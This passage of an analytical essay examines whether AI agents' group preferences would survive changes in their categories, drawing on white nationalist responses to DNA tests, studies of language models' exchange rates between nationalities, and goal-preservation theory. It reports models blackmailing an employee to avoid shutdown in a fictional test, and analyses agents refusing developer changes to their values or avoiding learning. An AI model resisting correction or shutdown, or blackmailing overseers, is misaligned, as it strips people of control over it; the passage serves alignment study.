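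The explanations were sometimes technically sophisticated. *How White nationalists mobilize genetics* (Panofsky, Dasgupta and Iturriaga, 2021) describes a woman who worried because a company had predicted that her blonde sister belonged to an African haplogroup. A haplogroup is a branch of the human family tree, traced in this case through mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers. One reply correctly explained that this DNA is a tiny part of the genome and has no effect on skin colour. Another pointed out that the company's predictions were inconsistent. Several of the members' criticisms of the tests resemble those that geneticists and anthropologists have made.

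Members sometimes attacked people over their results. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Genes for Racists?* describes a hostile response to someone who announced, with apparent pride, that they were 61 per cent European. But such attacks were rare, and members mostly directed them at people they suspected of trying to provoke the group. Kampourakis and Fux note that the reaction depended more on a user's attitude than on the result, and that humble users got more help than defensive ones. Members also treated long-standing members more gently than new ones. Acceptance by others therefore helped decide who counted as white, even though members believed that whiteness was a biological fact.

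### Redrawing the boundary of whiteness

Some discussions moved from one person's result to the definition of the group. Diverse: Issues in Higher Education reports that some members had begun to question whether requiring wholly European descent was practical. Panofsky told Akpan that these members started to consider a percentage once they saw how many of their own community would fail the rule. Donovan, Pasquetto and Pierre analysed 70 of these discussions and also describe members using genetic data to maintain their community's boundaries.

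According to Panofsky and colleagues, members suggested setting a maximum percentage of non-European ancestry, excluding certain haplogroups, or using a person's position on a chart of genetic similarity. They also considered replacing the idea of a single white race with that of several overlapping groups. An older definition of whiteness had required only that people look, live and act white and have white great-grandparents. Some members told users with unwelcome results that they could stay in the movement as long as they had no children.

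Two of these rules can give opposite answers. Suppose one white nationalist group accepts anyone with less than 2 per cent African ancestry, and another requires European haplogroups. A woman has a single African ancestor, ten generations back in her direct maternal line. The first group accepts her because her expected share of African ancestry is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. The second rejects her because she has inherited that ancestor's mitochondrial DNA. A man whose mother's father was African has about 25 per cent African ancestry, so the first group rejects him. The second accepts him because his mitochondrial DNA comes from his mother's mother and his Y chromosome from his father's father.

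Members did disagree in this way. One was fairly relaxed about small amounts of non-European ancestry in general, but wanted to exclude anyone who had it in a direct maternal or paternal line. Another answered that those lines have little influence on a person's traits and that mixture in the rest of the genome mattered more. Both were trying to preserve a loyalty to white people, but they attached it to different features. This is a human case of proxy rebinding, though unlike the agents in CoinRun, the members argued openly about which feature to use.

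The outcome also depended on existing rivalries. Panofsky and colleagues contrast American white nationalists, who used the tests to argue that white people were both pure and diverse, with European nationalists whom the historian Claude-Olivier Doron studied. The Europeans split into camps that favoured Mediterranean or northern peoples, and used similar data to argue over which peoples were Europe's true natives.

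The study is biased towards people who stayed loyal. Someone who gave up white nationalism after a DNA test might have stopped visiting Stormfront, and someone with a very unwelcome result might never have posted it. The study therefore doesn't rule out that such tests change some people's minds, but it does show that a community can learn a good deal of genetics, find that its category doesn't fit its own members, and adjust the category instead of giving up its loyalty. Paul's *UCLA Study* reports that Panofsky concluded that genetic information cannot be relied on to change white nationalists' views.

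### How far this applies to artificial agents

People may hold on to a group for reasons that an artificial agent lacks. A Stormfront member who concluded that whiteness was meaningless might lose friends and a source of pride. Tony McAleer, a co-founder of Life After Hate, an organisation that helps people leave white supremacist groups, told Akpan that putting members in personal contact with the people they hate works much better than correcting their facts. If the need for friendship and pride explains the members' behaviour, an agent without it might give up a discredited category more readily. But the agent could still acquire a substitute in training, as the CoinRun agent did although it had no identity to protect.

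Most of the experiments also involved much smaller changes than those an advanced agent might undergo. Participants learned a fact or two and usually answered questions soon afterwards, still using the concepts of nation and race they had used all their lives. An agent that stopped using those concepts for prediction would have changed far more, and it might also be much better at noticing when its reasons no longer supported its preference. Roth and colleagues' finding about people who knew more genetics is a modest reason to expect better understanding to weaken essentialism. But it may not, since the Stormfront members who knew the most genetics used their knowledge to defend a loyalty they already had.

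## Do current AI systems have group preferences to carry over?

The 5-to-1 agent has its weights written into a formula, so it is clear what an ontological shift would have to preserve. Nobody writes such weights into a language model. If a model favours one nationality over another, it acquired the preference in training, and researchers have to infer it from the model's choices. They have found choices that seem to reflect national preferences, but the size and even the direction of these preferences can depend on how they ask.

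### From choices to exchange rates

The best-known attempt is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who treated lives from different countries as goods and worked out how a model would trade one for another. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe two outcomes, such as a certain number of people from one country being saved from a terminal illness and a different number from another country. Ask the model which it prefers, and accept only "A" or "B" as an answer. Repeat the question ten times in each order.
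2. Fit a Thurstonian model to the answers. This assumes that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. For each country, fit the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the mean utilities, where N is the number of people.
4. Find the numbers of people from two countries that have equal utility. Their ratio is the exchange rate.

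If two outcomes have mean utilities of 1.5 and 1.0 and variances of 0.125 each, the model should choose the first about 84 per cent of the time. If the curves for two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the vertical gap between the curves. A gap of 1.15 gives a rate of 10 to 1 if the slope is 0.5, but only about 3 to 1 if the slope is 1. A modest difference in utility can therefore produce a large exchange rate when the curves are fairly flat. If the slopes differ, the rate also depends on how many lives are involved.

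By this method, GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues report that it ranked American lives well below Chinese ones, and Chinese below Pakistani. In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium (2025) reads their chart as ranking lives, from most to least valued, in the order Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, with one Nigerian life worth about 20 American ones. In a similar experiment on religion, GPT-4o would give up about ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

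Suppose the northern clinic had three Japanese patients and the southern clinic had ten Americans. At ten to one, the three Japanese lives would be worth 30 American ones, so GPT-4o would fund the northern clinic. The 5-to-1 agent would also choose three compatriots over ten foreigners. However, the people GPT-4o appears to favour are not citizens of its developer's home country.

There is much less evidence on species. Mazeika and colleagues list animal species among the goods they compared, and mention goats as a possible reference point, but their February 2025 paper gives no exchange rates between species, such as how many animals a model would trade for a human. The main text of the version presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year adds only that some rates favoured AI systems over animals.

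According to the revised paper, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of GPT-4o's choices between pairs the researchers held back, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. The utilities also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, introduced typing errors or relabelled the options. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have coherent value systems. Critics largely accepted that the choices were coherent but doubted that the exchange rates measured how much the model valued a life.

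### Rewording the question

The questions asked which of two observations about the world implied a better state of affairs. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a model could take this as a question about which piece of news it would rather hear. For example, news that someone has been cured of malaria is good news in Nigeria, where the disease is common. In the United States, it also reveals that someone caught malaria there, which might mean an outbreak. A model could prefer the Nigerian news and still value the two lives equally.

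Nostalgebraist reran the experiments with reworded options. An option that saved people from one country now also stated that the people in the other option would die.

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but the differences shrank enough to change decisions. With the original wording, three Japanese patients would count for as much as 18.6 Americans, so the northern clinic would win. With the new wording, they would count for as much as 5.1 Americans, and the southern clinic would win. Because the estimates were noisy, Nostalgebraist was unsure whether the remaining religious differences were distinguishable from equality.

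Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that the questions were meant to compare states of the world, and that malaria was a misleading example because people everywhere die of terminal illnesses. Mazeika also reported that adding the words "who would otherwise die" made little difference to the rates. This result weakens the explanation based on surprising news, but it doesn't explain why stating the same choice more fully changed the rates so much. A weight that depends on whether someone mentions the deaths is unlikely to be a settled value.

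They also disagreed about whether the answers predict what a model would do. Nostalgebraist pointed out that the models were answering a questionnaire and could presumably tell that no lives were at stake. Mazeika and colleagues had also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The models were therefore somewhat consistent across the two kinds of question, but both kinds were hypothetical.

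### Allowing a neutral answer

In the original experiments, a model had no option to answer that two lives mattered equally. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether this restriction had produced the ranking. They asked GPT-4o to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another, using the same 11 countries. GPT-4o answered on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle in one version, and on a four-point scale without that option in the other.

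When the middle option was available, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries, so all 11 countries scored 0.50. Without it, a ranking reappeared. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their results confirm that forced choices produce a hierarchy but don't measure how steep it is.

Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this. They found that when models are indifferent between two options in a forced choice, they often pick the same letter regardless of the order. GPT-4o tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split, so the two options should get equal utilities even if the model can't say that it is indifferent.

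But a model might also break ties consistently. For example, an impartial agent might always pick the country that comes first in the alphabet when two options are equally good. It would always save one Brazilian over one German, but it would save two Germans over one Brazilian. Because Khan and colleagues only compared one life with one life, their forced-choice ranking could come entirely from tie-breaking. Tie-breaking could not explain an exchange rate of ten to one, which implies that the model would save one Japanese person rather than, say, five Americans. Nobody in this dispute has reported offering GPT-4o a neutral answer when the numbers were unequal, which would be a better test of whether it has weights like those of the 5-to-1 agent.

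A neutral answer may also be a habit that a model learned in training. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly. They regard the pattern in its forced choices as more revealing than the denial. Khan and colleagues conclude instead that a model largely constructs its answers in response to the format of the question. In a separate experiment with survey questions about values, they found that reversing the order of the answer options often shifted a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

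### Reasoning before answering

In the original experiments, models answered with a single letter and couldn't write out any reasoning. In the discussion with Nostalgebraist, Mazeika said the team had new results in which reasoning before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. Mazeika compared the two sets of answers to people's quick reactions and considered judgements, and agreed that the models didn't have a single utility function.

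Mazeika gave no figures and said the results would soon be in the paper, but the main text of the revised version doesn't report them. The claim is plausible, since "all lives have equal value" is an obvious thing to write when thinking about such a question, but it is weaker evidence than the published rates.

Reasoning doesn't simply remove a model's biases, either. Khan and colleagues had models compare pairs of job application letters that expressed different cultural values, such as long-term or short-term thinking. Asking the models to explain their choice in two or three sentences before rating the letters significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. In a choice between one life and another, valuing both equally is an obvious neutral answer, but these comparisons had no such answer.

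### Newer models

In October 2025, arctotherium, working alone on a small budget, used the published code to repeat the exchange-rate experiment on newer models. The repeat covered the 11 countries in the original chart and mostly used the question about terminal illness, with no reasoning, because reasoning would have made each run about 100 times more expensive.

The models valued nationalities differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results were closest to GPT-4o's, with Nigerians at the top and Americans and Europeans well below the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost impartial, valuing Nigerians, its most favoured group, only 33 per cent more than the French, its least favoured. DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 were similarly even, although V3.2 put Americans first. For GPT-5, arctotherium used a question about deaths instead of cures and found almost equal values, but two smaller models in the same family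 gave very unequal ones, with GPT-5 Nano valuing one Pakistani life at about 20 Indian lives.

At the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, three people of any one nationality would not outweigh ten people from elsewhere. If these rates are right, training a language model on human writing doesn't inevitably produce unequal national weights.

The results for race were more consistent. Most models valued white people's lives less than those of other groups, by a factor of about 20 for GPT-5, while Grok 4 Fast treated all races roughly equally. The size of the difference again depended on the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a much smaller gap when arctotherium asked about extra years of healthy life instead of cures, valuing white people about half as much as others. On the question about deaths, it ranked people from the Middle East below white people, but this result is less reliable because many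 of the answers were unusable.

The experiment on immigration is especially relevant to ontological shifts because two of its categories, "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", cover largely the same people. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued undocumented immigrants more than any other group and illegal aliens less than every group except immigration agents. GPT-5 valued most kinds of immigrants about equally, including undocumented ones, but arctotherium's figures imply that it valued a legal immigrant about 11 times as much as an illegal alien.

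One reader suggested that the models were responding to how favourably people write about each label. If so, the value is attached to the word and not to the people it describes. The 5-to-1 agent may be unsure whether its loyalty belongs to citizens or to people with a certain ancestry, but these are different sets of people. A model that values the same people differently under two names would have inconsistent values even before any category changed. An elevenfold difference in the value of a life would need a justification even if "illegal alien" suggests something worse than a lack of papers.

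### The same choices in five settings

People mostly use language models for tasks, and seldom ask them abstract questions about whose life to save. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, examined whether the task affects a model's preferences. They presented each choice in five settings. In four, the model made the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The fifth, neutral setting contained only the question. In every setting, the model could reason briefly before answering.

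The study covered five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected more than 1.2 million choices in two experiments.

In the first, models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country had "better vibes" or cooler people, and two concerned democracy and life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair of settings for each model and question, and found a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of 300 comparisons. As a check, they reworded the questions for one model without changing the setting, and found a significant difference in only 10 per cent of comparisons. Changing the randomness of that model's answers made a difference in 5 per cent.

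Compared with their average rankings, all five models ranked poorer countries higher when writing a video script and richer countries higher in the neutral setting. Earlier researchers who found a bias towards rich countries used only neutral questions. But these rankings are not group preferences in the sense of the 5-to-1 formula. A traveller can think Italians are cooler than Norwegians without believing that an Italian's illness matters more.

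The second experiment bears more directly on whose interests count. Models chose between 50 outcomes, including averting a death or adding a year of life in each of seven world regions, saving 100 animals of various species, gaining or losing money, and preventing the shutdown of an AI system. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate set of utilities for each setting and set the value of "no change" to zero.

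The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between settings. The rank correlation between two settings averaged 0.96, where 1 means the order is identical. Models preferred saving lives to receiving money, and receiving money to owing it, whatever they were writing. But most individual outcomes moved up or down between at least two settings.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Median shift in exchange rates | Lowest correlation for human-life outcomes |
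|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69-fold | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15-fold | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33-fold | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49-fold | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68-fold | 0.96 |
| Average | 60.8% | 2.47-fold | 0.71 |

The exchange-rate column shows how much the ratio between two outcomes' utilities varied across settings, calculated as the largest ratio divided by the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, on average across the models. The monetary value of a human life, measured against outcomes of $1 million and $100 million, varied by a factor of about 1.9.

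If the 5-to-1 agent's weight for compatriots shifted that much, the weight might be 5 when the agent wrote a news article and about 2 when it wrote a video script. The northern clinic would score 15 in the first case and about 6 in the second, against 10 for the southern clinic, so which clinic the agent funded would depend on what it was writing.

This illustration probably makes the figure seem more precise than it is. The 2.47 covers all kinds of pairs, such as money and elephants, and doesn't specifically measure how rates between nationalities shift. It also compares the utilities of single outcomes, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated numbers of lives from a curve. Ratios become unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. For example, if an outcome's utility falls from 0.10 to 0.02, any other utility divided by it becomes five times as large, although the model's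 attitude has barely changed. This may explain some of the most extreme shifts, which exceeded 150-fold for one model. The median is much less sensitive to these unstable ratios.

The last column of the table is more directly about groups. Qwen3 30B ranked the human-life outcomes quite differently in some settings, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept almost the same order in all of them, even though its exchange rates were the least stable overall. This might mean that Claude has a fairly constant ranking of regions, but the list mixed deaths averted with years of life added, so the correlation would also be high if the model ranked every averted death above every added year.

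Claude's trade-offs between people and AI systems varied more between settings. In the school essay, it ranked preventing an AI system from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the setting changes what a model prefers or only what it thinks its user wants. A speechwriter with no loyalty to any country can still write a patriotic speech for a client. Likewise, a model might hold one set of preferences throughout and adapt its answers to each audience. The neutral setting wouldn't necessarily reveal those preferences, since a question without context is also an unusual situation with its own expected style. In this study, only the Reddit results were further from the others than those for the neutral setting.

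More capable models may not have preferences that are more stable across settings. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences, but they measured this with a bare question. In the five-setting study, the smallest model was the least sensitive to its setting, and the most capable, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive. Five models from four developers are too few to establish a trend, and developers have since released much more capable models.

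### Which preference would carry over?

De Blanc's method for translating values begins with a utility function. If a model has a different one in each setting, someone has to choose which to translate, in addition to choosing the translation. Suppose an agent gives compatriots a weight of 5 in one setting and 2 in another, and each of the three northern patients is a citizen with two national grandparents out of four. The northern clinic then has four possible scores:

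| What the translation preserves | Starting weight 5 | Starting weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 15 | 6 |
| Ancestry | 9 | 4.5 |

The southern clinic scores 10 in every case, so the northern clinic scores higher only if the agent starts from the higher weight and follows citizenship. This gives some support to the view that no translation is privileged, because the old value may be as indeterminate as the new category.

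An agent that worked in only one setting could avoid the first choice. For example, a system that only allocated hospital beds might apply the same weights every day, and those weights would in practice be its group preference. Problems would arise if the system were given a new task, or if its developers tried to predict its behaviour from a questionnaire.

A more reflective agent might notice that it ranks groups differently in different settings and try to reconcile the rankings. Ngo expects conflicts of this kind to lead agents to systematize their values. The agent could settle on giving all groups equal weight, since this favours none of its conflicting rankings, but it could also adopt the ranking from whichever setting it had encountered most often in training. Unstable weights are still not equal weights, because a model that favours Nigerians in one task and the French in another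 is partial in both.

The preferences that stay constant are broad ones. If models reliably rank saving lives above money but don't reliably rank one nationality above another, concern for people in general is more likely to survive an ontological shift than loyalty to any particular nation. Such models would then be more likely to end up impartial, without having reasoned their way to impartiality.

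Mazeika's unpublished finding about reasoning seems to favour the impartiality view more directly. If a model gives unequal weights in a quick answer and nearly equal ones after reflection, this resembles de Lazari-Radek and Singer's account of reason correcting a partial intuition. But the model has the same concept of nationality before and after it reasons, so this isn't an ontological shift.

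Training could also explain the movement towards equal weights. Developers reward models for treating people equally when they discuss nationality or race, and a model that writes out its reasoning has more chance to recognise a question about bias and give the approved answer. It would then be repeating a conclusion it had learned, without having worked out why it is true. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a model without rewarding egalitarian answers and check whether reasoning still brought its exchange rates closer to 1. They would also have to remove egalitarian arguments from the text it learned from, which would be much harder.

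## Would an agent protect its group preference?

Unlike a language model whose weights change with its task, the 5-to-1 agent has a settled preference to defend, and it might try to stop anyone from changing it. If it succeeded, a bias that entered the agent by accident could last indefinitely. But an ontological shift makes it unclear what the agent would have to do to keep its goal.

### The argument for goal preservation

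In an early and influential version of the argument, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them.

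The argument applies only to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and the 5-to-1 agent's group preference is a final goal. Suppose the agent chooses between the two clinics every year, and its developers offer to give everyone a weight of 1. With its present weights, it would fund the northern clinic and score 15 points a year. After the change, it would fund the southern clinic, which is worth 10 points by its present weights. It would lose 5 points a year, so it refuses the change.

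An impartial agent would refuse the opposite change because the change would lead it to fund 3 cures a year instead of 10. Goal preservation therefore protects whichever value the agent starts with.

Bostrom points out exceptions. An agent may change its goals to become a more trustworthy partner, or because it has a final goal about what kind of agent to be. It may also discard part of its utility function if storing that part takes too many resources for the difference it makes. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. The 5-to-1 agent might raise its weight on foreigners to 2 if foreign hospitals would otherwise refuse to work with it. It would then prefer the southern clinic, by 20 to 15. By its old weights, that choice would lose 5 points a year, so the hospitals' cooperation would have to be worth more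 than that to justify the change.

### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. In one of their models, the agent does two things at each step: it acts on the world, and it chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. What it chooses depends on how it scores its plans:

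- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if changing itself would not affect what it does.
- A **realistic** agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how its changed self would act.

Suppose that each kind of agent starts with weights of 5 and 1 and can raise everyone to 5, after which it would fund the southern clinic. It would give the two options these yearly scores:

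| Agent | Keep weights of 5 and 1 | Raise everyone to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 15 | 50 |
| Ignorant | 15 | 15 |
| Realistic | 15 | 10 |

The hedonistic agent prefers the change, but it would be even happier to give every possible outcome the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is its best policy, and it would then have no reason to fund either clinic. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might change its weights by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep them. It values an action at

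E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(history up to step k)], summed over k = t, t + 1, ...

where uₜ is its utility function at the present step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The expectation takes into account that the agent's changed self will choose the later actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version of it will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

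The theorem describes ideal agents that know the consequences of any change they make to themselves. It doesn't show that a language model would plan like a realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can create the incentives of a hedonistic agent.

A realistic agent will resist changes to its utility function even when its designers specified it wrongly, which Everitt and colleagues list as a drawback. If a programmer typed in the 5 because an employer wanted it, the agent would protect that number as firmly as one the programmer had chosen after years of moral reflection.

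Some language models have reasoned in a similar way about a national goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional test in which a model has the goal of serving American interests, learns that its company plans to shut it down, and finds evidence that the employee in charge is having an affair. Models that chose to blackmail him often justified it by reasoning that a shutdown would end their ability to serve American interests. But the goal came from the test, not the model's training, and the threat was a shutdown rather than a new set of weights.

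### Wording, list or role

The theorem avoids the problem of ontological shifts because its utility functions are defined over histories of actions and observations, not states of a world model. When its world model changes, an agent that cares about people outside itself has to decide what counts as the same utility function. Bostrom mentions in a note that an agent might change how it represents its goal to carry it into a new ontology. The argument for goal preservation gives the agent a reason to do this carefully, but doesn't settle which representation it should choose.

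Suppose the 5-to-1 agent's new model has separate entries for citizenship, ancestry, language and upbringing. Some years later, its nation merges with the southern patients' nation. Two of the three northern patients are adults who were undisputed members before the shift, and the third is a child born after it.

The agent could preserve the wording of its goal, "weight 5 for members of the nation". The child qualifies if the law makes her a citizen. After the merger, "the nation" might mean the new nation, which includes the southern patients, or the old one, which no longer has any members.

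The agent could instead preserve the list of people who were members before the shift. The merger would then make no difference, but the child would get a weight of 1, as would everyone born after her.

The agent could also preserve the role that membership played in its decisions. If membership identified people who maintained the same institutions and supported one another, the child gets 5 as soon as she is part of that arrangement. The southern patients get 5 when the two populations begin to share hospitals and taxes, which may be long after the merger treaty.

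| What the agent preserves | Northern clinic | Southern clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, applied to the new nation | 15 | 50 |
| Wording, applied to the old nation | 3 | 10 |
| List of earlier members | 11 | 10 |
| Role, before the institutions merge | 15 | 10 |
| Role, after the institutions merge | 15 | 50 |

The northern clinic wins only narrowly under the list. If another of its patients were a child born after the shift, it would score 7 and lose.

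Preserving the role seems closest to what a thoughtful patriot would want, but it requires the agent to know what the role was. Membership might also have identified the people the agent's government was responsible for treating. In that case, the southern patients would get 5 on the day the new government took over, even if they had never shared a hospital with the northerners.

A realistic agent can't decide using its present utility function, because that function scores outcomes in the old terms, which don't determine the answer in these cases. A hedonistic agent would easily choose the largest nation available, because 50 is the highest score in the table.

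### Translate, keep the old ontology, or avoid learning

An agent that expects a shift could translate its values in advance, using something like de Blanc's map, while its old categories still work and its designers can check the result. But someone would have to foresee the new ontology, and few people who favoured humans foresaw the question of Neanderthal ancestry. A mistake in the translation could also become permanent, because a realistic agent would defend its new utility function.

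An agent could also use the new ontology for prediction and keep the old one for evaluation. It would predict the effects of its actions with its best science, describe the results in its old categories, and score them as before, so it would never need a new utility function. Dai thought people cope with physics in much this way.

The agent risks seeking out whatever its old categories misdescribe. Suppose it can choose among ten projects that each deserve a score of 10, but the old categories wrongly describe one as a cure for ten compatriots and score it at 50. The agent will always choose that project, even though its other nine descriptions are accurate. Maintaining an outdated world model also takes memory and computation. If the old categories seldom changed a decision, Bostrom's point about storage would give the agent a reason to discard them.

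The agent could also avoid learning. Everitt and colleagues note that if learning changes an agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring, since unfamiliar actions usually lower its expected score. Some Stormfront members did something similar when they rejected ancestry tests altogether.

This strategy keeps the agent ignorant, which may harm the people it favours. Suppose a better model of disease would multiply the cures at either clinic by g, but would also lead the agent to fund the southern clinic from then on. By its present weights, the agent would score 10g if it learned and 15 if it didn't, so it should learn if g is more than 1.5, even though it knows that it will lose its loyalty. The agent also has to guess which subjects to avoid, and it may not recognise a dangerous discovery until it has made it.

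### Whether trained values carry over

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some of the most relevant evidence on whether values learned in training hold in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained the model in several ways and tested it again.

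They first trained the AI on about 10,000 examples of it behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests. This only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on situations like the tests could improve the test results, but it didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations.

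Training material that was less like the tests generalised better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This cut misbehaviour on the tests to about zero and improved the model's results in the audits. In another experiment, they used documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why) and stories about AI systems behaving well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a further experiment, the benefits of constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

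Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that explanations can also determine how a model applies what it learns to new cases. They first trained models on documents about a Model Spec, which sets out how a model should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. Similarly, two agents could learn from the same patients to favour people who have both citizenship and national ancestry. If one had read that loyalty rests on shared institutions and the other that it rests on descent, they might treat a naturalised citizen differently.

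A later assessment from Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some kinds of training carried over badly. They worked mostly with two older models and don't fully understand why their best methods succeed. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in a test had a name other than Claude.

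None of these experiments involved an ontological shift, because the models kept their concepts and only the situations changed. But if values often fail to carry over to a new situation, it would be optimistic to assume they will carry over to a new set of categories.

Suppose developers train a model on thousands of cases in which it treats citizens and foreigners equally, and the model later comes to classify people by ancestry and upbringing instead. The training in equal treatment may not cover the new categories. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models fall back on what they learned from their original training text when safety training doesn't cover a situation. If the model learned from that text to favour some ancestries, a bias that seemed gone could return.

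A bias trained in by example might be just as fragile as impartiality taught the same way, but one that came from the original training text might reappear in each new setting. The evidence suggests that values taught with explanations are more likely to survive. Teaching the reasons for impartiality should therefore help preserve it, but the same method could strengthen a reasoned loyalty to compatriots.

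### Fixed translations and revisable ones

Designers who want an agent to remain impartial have good reasons to fix its translation. They can examine a fixed rule before they rely on it, and nobody can later persuade the agent to abandon it. A revisable rule gives power to whoever controls the revisions. An agent that deferred to the Dominican court, for example, would have stopped favouring the people the court excluded.

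An agent might also influence the people who revise its rule. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes utility functions that evaluate outcomes at one time by the values of humans at another. If the agent judged the 2060 results of its actions by people's values in 2030, it could gain nothing by persuading people in 2060 to accept a more convenient definition of "compatriot".

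The case for revision is that the first translation may be wrong. The people of 2030 might have no view about a merger, or about citizens who copy their minds. Designers also can't test a rule on categories nobody has thought of. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a central research question is how well measurements of a model's behaviour generalise to unfamiliar situations. Hibbard also considers systems that adapt to humanity's values as humanity evolves, while keeping their designers' underlying intention constant.

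A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let q be the probability that the first translation is wrong, c the probability that revision would correct a wrong translation, and r the probability that it would spoil a right one. Leaving the translation open is safer if

qc > (1 − q)r

Suppose revision corrects a wrong translation with probability c = 0.5 and spoils a correct one with probability r = 0.1. When q, the probability that the first translation is wrong, is 0.3, the agent ends up with a wrong translation 30 per cent of the time if its designers lock in the first one and 22 per cent of the time if they allow revision. When q is only 0.1, the figures are 10 and 14 per cent, so locking it in is safer. This gives designers a reason to lock in the weights of undisputed cases and leave mixed cases open to revision, since they are much more likely to be wrong about the mixed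 ones.

A realistic agent will accept revisions only if its present utility function gives it a reason to, so the designers would have to build in that reason from the start. Using one of Bostrom's exceptions, they could give the agent a final goal of having whatever weights certain people approve after careful thought. They would still have to specify who those people are. If they chose the nation's parliament, the agent would need to know which parliament that was after the merger.
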